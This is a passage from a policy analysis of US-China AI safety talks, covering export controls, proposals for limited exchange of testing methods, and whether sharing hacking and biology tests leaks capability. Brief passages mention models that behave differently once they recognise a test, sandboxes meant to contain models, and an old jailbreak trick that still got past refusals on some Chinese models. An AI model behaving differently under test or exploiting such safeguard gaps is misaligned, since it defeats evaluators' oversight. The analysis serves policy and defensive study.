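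So far this is a prediction about what WAICO will become. Xinhua's account of the founding agreement lists broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and does not mention testing models. IAPP, a privacy and AI governance association, instead sees WAICO as a response to the American-led Pax Silica initiative, in which 24 countries cooperate on supplies of chips and critical minerals. An analyst at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now, but worries that Serbia, a European state, has lent it legitimacy by joining WAICO.

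China's standing also comes from its models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference opened. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's offer to lead on governance would win little support without models that people around the world want to use. If so, Western governments that refused to exchange test methods would deprive China of only a minor source of prestige.

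Standards bodies may matter more than WAICO, because their decisions affect trade directly. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company whose home rules become the international standard therefore already complies with regulations that its rivals still have to meet. Applying this logic to AI in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) expect the spread of Chinese rules to make exporting easier for Chinese developers and to raise costs for American ones.

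They also show how political content could enter a safety standard. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs an AI Safety Benchmark whose "content safety" category covers sensitive politics, including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If a country adopted a similar benchmark as its safety test for public chatbots, an American model that answered frankly about Taiwan could fail. Western testers would make this outcome easier if they agreed to a common definition of "safety assessment" without settling its scope. They can avoid it by agreeing only on tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

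Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the United States should still take part in multilateral bodies and shape the rules, because Beijing gains diplomatically even when its engagement is mostly for show. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, agrees that American withdrawal is bound to increase Chinese influence in international organisations, but adds that the organisations themselves may lose influence and that the hardest problems will need both countries to be directly involved.

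The record gives neither side of this argument much support. Beijing proposed WAICO when it had no official talks with Washington on AI, and founded it two months after Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, so neither exclusion nor engagement prevented a rival institution. Wong and Fedasiuk also make a case for negotiating over international rules, which Washington could do without recognizing any Chinese laboratory as a fellow tester.

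### Safety talk for chips

Half of the FDD prediction about bargaining came true within two months. According to McGuire, the Chinese diplomats at the Geneva meeting complained about export controls on AI chips. McGuire ran the policy and distrusts Beijing, but Singer, who wants more talks, also describes a Chinese delegation that aimed to lift the controls. Since the two disagree about engagement but give the same account, Beijing probably did try to use the meeting to get chips. The other half of the prediction was wrong, because Washington refused to trade chips for safety promises.

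The same pattern has held in 2026. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that four months after the May summit in Beijing, the two governments had signed nothing on AI, and the American chips already licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped. When the New York talks opened in September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they did not cover controls on AI chips or the machines that make them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that reopening these controls has been Beijing's most consistent aim.

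Washington then tightened the controls during the talks. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use advanced American chips without importing them. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Beijing was using the safety talks to seek looser controls, it had gained little.

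Opponents can still point to bargains over export controls that had nothing to do with safety. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes two. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, as part of a package in which China relaxed its own controls on rare earths. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China, provided the US government received a quarter of the revenue. American officials have therefore shown that they will trade export controls for something they want badly enough.

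This is more worrying because the officials who discuss AI also negotiate tariffs and rare earths. They are Bessent and Greer for the United States, and the vice-premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang for China. When they met in September, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to expire on 10 November. Only American policy keeps chips out of a deal on these issues, and a president who wanted one could change that policy quickly. A separate channel run by testers would be less exposed to such bargaining, because CAISI cannot grant export licences.

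Mark MacCarthy, a scholar who supports the talks, thinks the fear is out of date because Beijing no longer wants American chips. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), he argues that Chinese leaders would rather accept weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend permanently on a country that could cut off their supply. He wrote just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and he expected the resignation to lead to tighter controls without ending the dialogue.

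MacCarthy may be right about the government, but Harding and Smith report that Chinese companies are lobbying for better American chips even as Beijing discourages them from relying on those chips. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. MacCarthy's argument also does not apply to chipmaking machines. Beijing wants its own chip industry, so it has good reason to want these machines and still has something to bargain for.

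McGuire proposes talking only about safety while closing every loophole in the controls. He estimated before the May summit that China was about eight months behind, and thought strict controls could extend that to 18 or 24 months. He expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only when it fears American AI, just as Washington and Moscow reached their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that Beijing would then want a deal that put even modest limits on American AI, and would be far more likely to keep to it.

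The gap has not widened so far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. His estimate and McGuire's may not measure quite the same thing. McGuire could also reply that nobody has tried full pressure yet, and that November's rule closes only one of the gaps he lists, which also include smuggling and China's legal chip purchases.

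Pressure may also make Chinese officials less willing to discuss safety. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for both chip restrictions and cooperation with China on the pace of AI. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But Chinese officials still met the Americans for talks in New York the following week.

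### The next meeting and the race

Harding and Smith also describe an "engagement trap", in which talks make Washington hold back. Chinese diplomats tell American leaders that stable relations depend on the United States avoiding competitive actions, without mentioning the damage done by Chinese espionage and chip smuggling. Beijing also makes sure that another high-level meeting is always coming up, so officials who propose a sanction are told it would spoil the next meeting. Measures that would have protected American interests are then delayed or never taken, even though nobody decided to give them up.

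The 2026 calendar fits this description, with leaders' meetings in May, September and November and another due in mid-December. So does Xiao Qian's request that Washington avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. American conduct mostly does not. US agencies made their distillation accusations shortly before the New York talks, and Washington did not hold the November chip rule until after the Shenzhen summit. The analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new chip curbs among the threats to the truce. Still, officials may have quietly dropped other measures to protect the talks, which would leave no public trace. Harding and Smith do see a general softening since April 2025, when China restricted its mineral exports. That would suggest that fear of losing rare earths restrains Washington more than any wish to protect the AI talks.

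R Street also fears that AI talks could drift into limits on development, especially if finance officials want a result to announce. It compares this risk to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the main naval powers' battleship tonnage. When Japan left the system in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer observed. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing wants AI talks to lead to such limits, because it would benefit from slowing everyone else while speeding up itself.

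Exchanging testing practices does not by itself slow anyone down. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree separately on a limit, and Washington shows no interest in one. The main Western calls to slow down have come from people inside the AI companies who worry about their own models, and Amodei wants to keep restricting China's chips during a slowdown. Complacency about Chinese safety seems a more realistic danger. If Chinese testers adopt a familiar method, a Western official may start to trust their scores because the reports look like Western ones, even though the method can be applied dishonestly.

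R Street also objects to Bessent's role because it sees no reason for the Treasury to help set technical norms for AI safety. In June, Bessent explained the arrangement by calling himself one of the "point people" on AI policy and the point person for economic relations with China (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Trump administration runs the dialogue through the trade channel, so responsibility went to Bessent, who already dealt with He Lifeng.

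He is also among the most outspoken believers in an AI race with China. He told the same audience that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, greater than safety problems or job losses. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he said in September that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter".

Bessent sees no conflict between these positions. He believes the Chinese are willing to talk only because the United States is ahead, so protecting the lead also protects the dialogue. This priority makes complacency at the top of the American delegation unlikely, but it limits the safety exchange. Bessent has already said he would choose the lead over sharing a method that might narrow it even slightly.

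If Bessent is right that Beijing talks because it is behind, its officials may hope to catch up, as McGuire believes. They may also fear what American models could do to China. A delegation that wanted chips would keep raising export controls, while a frightened one would ask how American laboratories control their models.

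## The case for limited exchange

Some researchers accept most of what both camps believe. They think a dangerous Chinese model could harm people in the West, and they also expect Beijing to use any talks to catch up if it can. They still support talks, but only on a short list of subjects, without bargaining, and in terms too general to help a dishonest partner much. Matt Sheehan, who shares the supporters' reasons for wanting talks, set out the fullest version of these limits in July 2026.

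### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks the decisions that matter most for safety happen inside each country. A government that fears what its own models could do has reason to test them and add safeguards, whatever its rival does or promises. Sheehan doubts that the two governments could agree on binding limits now, and treats such an agreement as a bonus.

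The talks would help testers in both countries do better work and show each government what the other is doing, so that neither has to assume the worst. China also has four years' experience with compulsory model registration and testing, and Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from that system without copying the censorship it was built to serve.

Neither government makes promises in a limited exchange, so neither has to trust the other to keep them. Sheehan wants officials to gain confidence in the other side's understanding of the dangers, not in its intentions. If Chinese officials can explain in detail how a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen and how they test for it, the Americans know that their counterparts see the danger. They can also infer that Beijing doesn't want terrorists to have such a model, which gives them some reason to expect real testing. The inference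 is weaker for hacking, because a state that understands AI-driven hacking well may want to do more of it.

Sheehan rules out trading safety for chips on similar grounds. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that tested its models only to obtain chips would have little reason to continue once it had them. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he would end the talks. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in their July proposal for Brookings, would likewise bar American officials from using safety talks to slow Chinese AI or to press Chinese companies to stop publishing their weights. This excludes the kind of deal McGuire hopes for, in which both countries accept some limits on development.

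American officials would find it awkward to leave the talks, for example over chips, because the talks are part of a larger trade package. The September summit produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel together with a two-month extension of the trade truce, work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of American coal, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Testers who met separately from the trade negotiators could stop and restart their meetings more easily.

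### How much detail

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a more cautious exchange in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025). The paper suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, because much safety technology can also make models more capable. For example, a test of hacking skill could help to train that skill, and research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. American and Chinese officials would instead compare how they manage risk, where they draw red lines, how they run testing institutes and how companies report incidents. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials would have something to learn.

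RAND favours talking mainly because it could make closer cooperation possible later. When the United States shared its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, experts from the two countries already had a history of contact. Washington had no such history with China or Pakistan, and RAND thinks this hindered sharing even though circumstances favoured it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

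In their Brookings proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander favour more exchange, although they call their expectations modest. They want each side to share its "approaches and tools", including testing protocols and red-teaming techniques, for a few risks that both recognise.

The proposals differ widely in what they would let testers share about the simulated company network used in British and American hacking tests. RAND would have American officials explain who decides what happens after a model completes the attack. Sheehan would also let testers say that they give the model software tools and repeat each run many times, but would fall back on broader terms if even that seemed risky. Brookings might let testers hand over the software that runs the test, though MacCarthy and Schonander do not specify whether "tools" includes the tasks themselves. Sheehan's version seems the best of the three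 because it covers how to test and lets officials pull back.

Limited exchange can still cover useful subjects. At a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested discussing how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain a model during testing. Better sandboxes protect whoever uses them without making the models more capable.

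Hacking is probably a poor first subject for an exchange, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons a better one. Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts on 12 possible topics, and help with these weapons ranked near the top for feasibility and importance combined. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six came from unofficial talks or AI safety work. Kimmel found them mostly through professional contacts, so the poll is only suggestive, but Asia Society reaches a similar view. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain such weapons, whereas American complaints about Chinese hacking would get in the way of any discussion of cyber tests.

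### Expertise without authority

Even with a well-chosen subject, the talks need the right people. Asia Society identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury has the president's confidence and leads the talks, but its small staff has little experience with AI.

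Chinese responsibilities are just as scattered. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes can test for frontier risks but cannot give orders to companies. The internet regulator can give those orders, but its expertise is in content. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank or technical staff to direct the institutes or the regulator. CnAISDA, the obvious partner for CAISI, does not test models itself.

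Suppose a tester from Shanghai learns in such talks that a company should run each attack many times before calling its model harmless. The tester can't make a Chinese company like Moonshot do this. A vice-premier could, but wouldn't know whether Moonshot had done it well. Asia Society thinks this gap between expertise and authority explains why agreements between leaders so often fade, leaving "a channel rather than a process".

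MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending senior officials and technical experts together. This would improve the meeting but would not by itself give the experts any power at home. Asia Society instead expects several layers to develop, in which testers talk to each other, political officials supervise them, and narrow measures address risks that both sides already recognise. Washington could begin alone by giving CAISI a seat in the delegation. In mid-November EconoTimes noted that neither government had publicly named the people who would staff the incident channel.

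### What each route can carry

Only official talks allow governments to make commitments, including on whom to call in an emergency. They also give Chinese experts permission to take part. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed the importance of this permission from the top at the October event. He proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Governments can also share general testing practices through official talks. But these talks are easily disrupted. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate.

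Unofficial expert talks are less exposed to such shocks. Concordia AI, an organisation that links Chinese and Western safety researchers, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed joint statements on red lines with Western colleagues. Participants can safely discuss whatever they would be willing to publish, such as experimental design or tests that went wrong. They should go no further, because some of the Chinese institutions involved also build models. The unofficial group in Kimmel's poll rated almost every topic more feasible than the former officials did, which may reflect better technical knowledge or less experience of negotiating with Beijing.

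Companies know the most about elicitation, so they have the most to give away. They can share some safeguards with less risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Chinese companies could use a similar filter on their online services, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Sharing access to the models themselves is not an option for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws.

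Governments already exchange testing practices through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, but China is not a member. If it joined, the other members would probably move their sensitive work into smaller groups, because a network can share only what it would give its least trusted member. The full network could still share common definitions and harmless practice tests. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the American-Chinese dialogue growing into a similar forum with no power to make rules. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' think tank LSE IDEAS, see two risks in multilateral cooperation: competing G7-led and China-led systems could split technical standards, and new international bodies could lack substance.

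### Britain as go-between

A third country could also carry messages and host meetings, and Britain wants to do this. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, saw AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between London and Beijing. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 is a promising forum because both the United States and China belong to it.

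The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

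A go-between can safely carry published standards, since anyone can read them. Private information is much harder to carry because the institute tests American models before release, and American companies would object if it passed on what it learned. Chinese officials may also not see Britain as neutral. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" while calling it America's closest ally, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. In the same speech, he announced a British-American partnership on AI in defence (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). The institute also assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. If the institute drafts the standards without Chinese testers, Beijing can treat them as American standards issued by Britain.

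Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the British government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Britain will be asking others to accept safeguards it has not yet enacted. Chatham House warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs support from both Washington and Beijing; Trump rejects global AI rules.

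### European interests

European governments have less reason than Washington to care who leads the AI race, because most of the leading models come from elsewhere. They have more interest in good tests of the models they receive, including American ones. In June 2026 an American export order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew Fable from the public. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Asia Society thinks the episode may have pushed governments and companies abroad to look at Chinese open models, because Washington cannot cut off access to them. A European health ministry considering those models would want reliable assessments of them, regardless of how the assessments affected the American lead.

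Many European governments also prefer wider agreements. In September, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Ireland. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and urged other countries to prepare for the coordination that a crisis might make possible. The incident channel agreed in September includes only the United States and China, so if China used it to warn of a dangerous model, Germany would depend on the United States to pass the warning on.

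### Would it stay limited, and would it matter?

Opponents expect any exchange to grow, and the people proposing limited exchange give them some reason to. Kimmel wants a working group that starts with easy information-sharing and "ratchets up" into real cooperation. Kyle Chan would "build this as we go along", and MacCarthy and Schonander say red lines might be added to the agenda once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. RAND's argument for early contact depends on cooperation growing later. A government that agreed to limited exchange on the promise that it would stay limited would be misunderstanding what most of these advocates propose.

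Limited exchange with China has not expanded so far. The Geneva dialogue ended after one meeting, and years of unofficial talks have not led governments to run joint tests. Each expansion requires a decision, and an official who hands over a test item knows that it has been shared. Careless answers are harder to prevent. An engineer who explains why a model failed at first and what made it succeed may give away an elicitation technique in a sentence, without anyone deciding to widen the exchange. Negotiators can reduce this risk by agreeing with developers beforehand which questions testers may answer.

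Supporters of fuller sharing worry instead that talks without detail would change nothing. RAND's version is the most open to this criticism. Two governments could agree that no company should release a model that helps a beginner make a pathogen, and a Chinese laboratory with poor tests could still honestly report that its model was safe. Sheehan's version does better, because a tester who knows that models may recognise a test will be less ready to trust a clean result. But Western institutes publish much of this advice, and competent Chinese testers have probably read it. The talks would also let them ask questions and, if senior officials attended, make it more likely that somebody with power would act on the answers.

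Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. Asia Society expects even its layered arrangement to take at least one to two years, a long time when Chinese models improve from month to month.

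## Does sharing test methods give away capability?

Everyone who proposes a limited exchange separates what testers may explain from what they should keep to themselves. Where the line belongs depends on what a rival laboratory could do with each part of an assessment. Capability leakage occurs when a safety exchange passes on knowledge that helps the other side build stronger or more dangerous models. Opponents tend to see this danger in any exchange on testing, while supporters see it in a few techniques. The evidence mostly favours the supporters, but there are serious exceptions, which differ between hacking and biology.

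### Four risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed framework in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The group includes Scott Singer, who favours talks with Beijing, and two researchers from RAND, which published the more cautious proposal. They distinguish four risks of cooperation. Joint work might advance the whole field, so that every developer, not only the leader, has more powerful models. It might help the rival more than the leader, which narrows the gap. It might expose secrets from outside AI, because estimating what an AI-driven attack would do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it might let a partner commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

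Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of joint work against these risks and find two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on. One is research on verification methods, which usually test a claim already made about an AI system and so need not uncover anything new about it. The other is writing protocols and best practices, which mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers rate evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power, as harder.

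A test measures a model without improving it, so joint evaluations are unlikely to push the frontier forward directly. The greater concern is the rival's relative gain, because some testing methods can also be used to improve a model's performance. For example, testers tell a model to "think step by step" to bring out its best performance. This instruction made models much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A score for a dangerous ability would also show anyone who wanted that ability whether they were getting closer to it. Finally, a joint test may require each side to open its models and systems to the other.

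They do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether. They see little risk in sharing the software that runs tests, studying why test results are unreliable, or testing for false and biased content. They ranked broad areas by judgement, without measurements, and did not compare the benefits, so a low-risk subject could also be less useful. "Evaluations" also covers several things that reveal very different amounts of information.

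### What a rival would learn from each part

An American institute might discuss two tests with a Chinese counterpart: the simulated company network for hacking and the wet-lab proxy study for biology.

The list of risk categories gives away nothing, because both governments already discuss hacking and biological weapons in public. Thresholds reveal more about policy than about technology. If CAISI said that one complete break-in in ten attempts calls for extra safeguards, Chinese officials would learn how much risk Americans tolerate and when an American company might have to delay a release, but their engineers would be no closer to a better model. The same is true of the biological test, where the threshold might be how much faster beginners work with the model's help.

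General testing software is also safe to hand over, and Britain has already published its own, Inspect. The danger is sabotage, particularly if the two sides write the software together. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in the open and paying people who find flaws in it. Testers could take the same precautions with evaluation software.

The threat model is harder to judge because it can be vague or exact. In cybersecurity, a vague version might be that a gang can buy passwords but cannot spread through a network, which would surprise no one in the field. In biology, it might be that beginners fail at practical steps that textbooks leave out. An exact version would name those steps, showing a weapon maker where to concentrate even though it contained nothing about AI. Specialists could safely discuss only the vague version.

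Test results also vary in how much they give away. The British and American institutes published Kimi K3's average of 17 steps out of 32, which probably did little for Moonshot. A breakdown by step would help Moonshot more, because it would show where the model gets stuck and so what to train next. Scores for an unreleased American model would show Beijing how far ahead the United States is. A biological test that found an open-weight model helped users a lot would warn health authorities, but it would also show malicious users which model to download.

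Sharing elicitation recipes risks giving away more general capability than sharing any other part of a test, and Bucknall and colleagues single them out. The tools, prompts and extra training that get a model through the simulated network will often improve its ordinary programming too, and a recipe that draws out good laboratory advice would help with legitimate science as well as with weapons. But much of elicitation is common knowledge. Any competent developer knows to give a model a command line, a long run and several attempts. The valuable secrets are particular prompts, training data and ways of organising the model's work, and they probably go out of date as models change.

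Learning about gaps in a model's safeguards would help a rival's hackers a great deal, though it would do almost nothing for its engineers. Someone who knows which wording gets past a model's refusals can use that model in an attack the same day, and a gap in a filter for biological questions would be just as easy to exploit. Developers therefore have good reason not to tell any foreign government about a gap until they have closed it. After that, sharing the information is useful for safety because other developers' models may have the same gap. An old trick that Alex Colville's team tried on DeepSeek and Alibaba models still worked long after OpenAI had blocked it.

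### Test items as training material

The remaining part is the test items themselves, which worry RAND because a model can practice on any task that a computer can grade. The model acts inside the simulated network, and the planted string shows whether it succeeded, so no human judge is needed. A developer can let the model try thousands of times, then either train it to imitate only the successful attempts or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each success. Neither method requires anyone on the developer's staff to know how the attack works.

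*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models improve at hacking when trained on successful attempts. The researchers wrote a program that turned 658 hacking exercises from a public teaching archive at Arizona State University into isolated, self-checking tasks. It took about half a second per exercise, where an expert working by hand may need an hour. Two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, then attempted the exercises repeatedly, sometimes with hints from published solutions, and together solved 274. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 486 of the successful attempts. On three other public benchmarks, the largest version's average success rate on a single try rose from 22.0 to 31.9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong closed model at the time, scored 39.0 per cent.

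The gain grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, at roughly two percentage points per hundred. At that rate, a government test set of 30 tasks, with two good solutions to each, would add a little over one point. This estimate is rough because government tasks are longer and more realistic than competition puzzles, so a model might learn more from each one, and because the models in the experiment were small and weak by late-2026 standards.

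Reinforcement learning can produce larger gains. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), researchers built a program that generates code-breaking puzzles from 50 families of algorithms and trained an agent on them. The share of new puzzles the agent solved within eight tries rose from 35 to 88 per cent. A program that generates tasks is much more valuable to a rival than a fixed list, because it can keep producing new practice material.

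It is less clear how far such training carries over to other kinds of attack. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a small model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involved kinds of flaw that the model had already practised, so its skill on unfamiliar flaws remains largely untested. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a weakness in automatic grading. The grader checks only whether the model found the string, so a model that stumbled on a shortcut gets full credit, and training then reinforces the shortcut.

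The best evidence about a strong laboratory comes from OpenAI. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on hacking challenges and, with web browsing, on biology tasks related to creating threats. It still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI had an interest in justifying the release, and models have improved greatly since. But the experiment suggests that practice on good tasks makes less difference than starting from a better model.

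Biology tests depend less on automatic grading, because no program can check whether a real laboratory experiment worked. Written questions with expert answers can still be used to train a model, and the answers may be dangerous even without one. When hacking test items are shared, the larger loss is usually the test itself, which the institute would have to replace.

### What rivals can already get

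Chinese laboratories already have many hacking tasks to choose from. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* mentions one public collection with more than 10,000 items, and Zhuo and colleagues needed only a public archive and an open model to make theirs. Developers do not even need working tasks, because *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to train hacking agents without running any test environment. It used 9,464 training examples, about 19 times as many as Zhuo and colleagues, and reached a slightly higher average score of 33.4 per cent. Chinese developers also write their own tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, lists a hacking benchmark that the company built itself.

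American companies also publish a good deal about their methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker who retrains the model, then compared the retrained model's biology scores with those of other open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. A Chinese tester who read this would learn how a serious assessment is designed, but not the tasks or the training recipe.

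Chinese laboratories may also gain much more from distilling American models than from any safety talk. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu) of doing this on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...*, 2026). The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the American companies' regional restrictions, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of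 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or they may have got the dates wrong.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but spent much of its reply defending distillation. A spokesperson described it as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the American reports and credited China's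 progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

If the agencies are right, a Chinese laboratory can train directly on millions of a model's answers, and a general talk about testing with CAISI's engineers would add very little. If they are wrong, Chinese developers have come close to the frontier mostly by their own efforts and need the talk even less. The accusations matter more as evidence of how Chinese companies would behave. A company that hides its identity to get around another's terms of use would presumably exploit anything a tester accidentally revealed. Distillation copies only what a model does for its users, so it would not reveal the US government's classified hacking benchmark or a gap in safeguards that a developer has found but not yet closed. Those still need protecting.

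The damage from a leak also depends on how far ahead the United States is. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind. The estimates already mentioned range from Raschka's three months to McGuire's eight, with AISI's figure for hacking in between. They measure different things, and Raschka's covers only publicly available models, so the gap between the two countries' unreleased models may be longer. RAND argued in January 2025 that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Losing ten days would erase a ninth of a three-month lead.

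### A break-even sum

Whether Americans should share Sheehan's imagined technique, the one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, can be written as a sum. Sharing pays if

(fall in the probability of disaster × harm) > (months of lead lost × value of a month of lead).

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that, over the next year, a Chinese model causes a disaster costing Western countries $1 trillion. Suppose also that "25 per cent safer" means the technique removes a quarter of the risk from developers who adopt it, and that those developers account for half the total risk. The probability of disaster then falls by 1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 percentage points, an expected saving of $1.25 billion.

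If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, a 2 per cent gain for China is worth 12 × log₂(1.02), or about a third of a month of progress. If a month of lead is worth $3 billion, the United States loses about $1 billion, which makes sharing only just worthwhile.

| Change to the starting case | Harm avoided | Cost of lost lead | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 billion | $1 billion | Yes, narrowly |
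| A month of lead is worth $30 billion | $1.25 billion | $10 billion | No |
| The chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent | $0.125 billion | $1 billion | No |
| The disaster costs $10 trillion | $12.5 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Adopters account for a tenth of the risk | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | No |
| The technique costs one day of lead | $1.25 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes |

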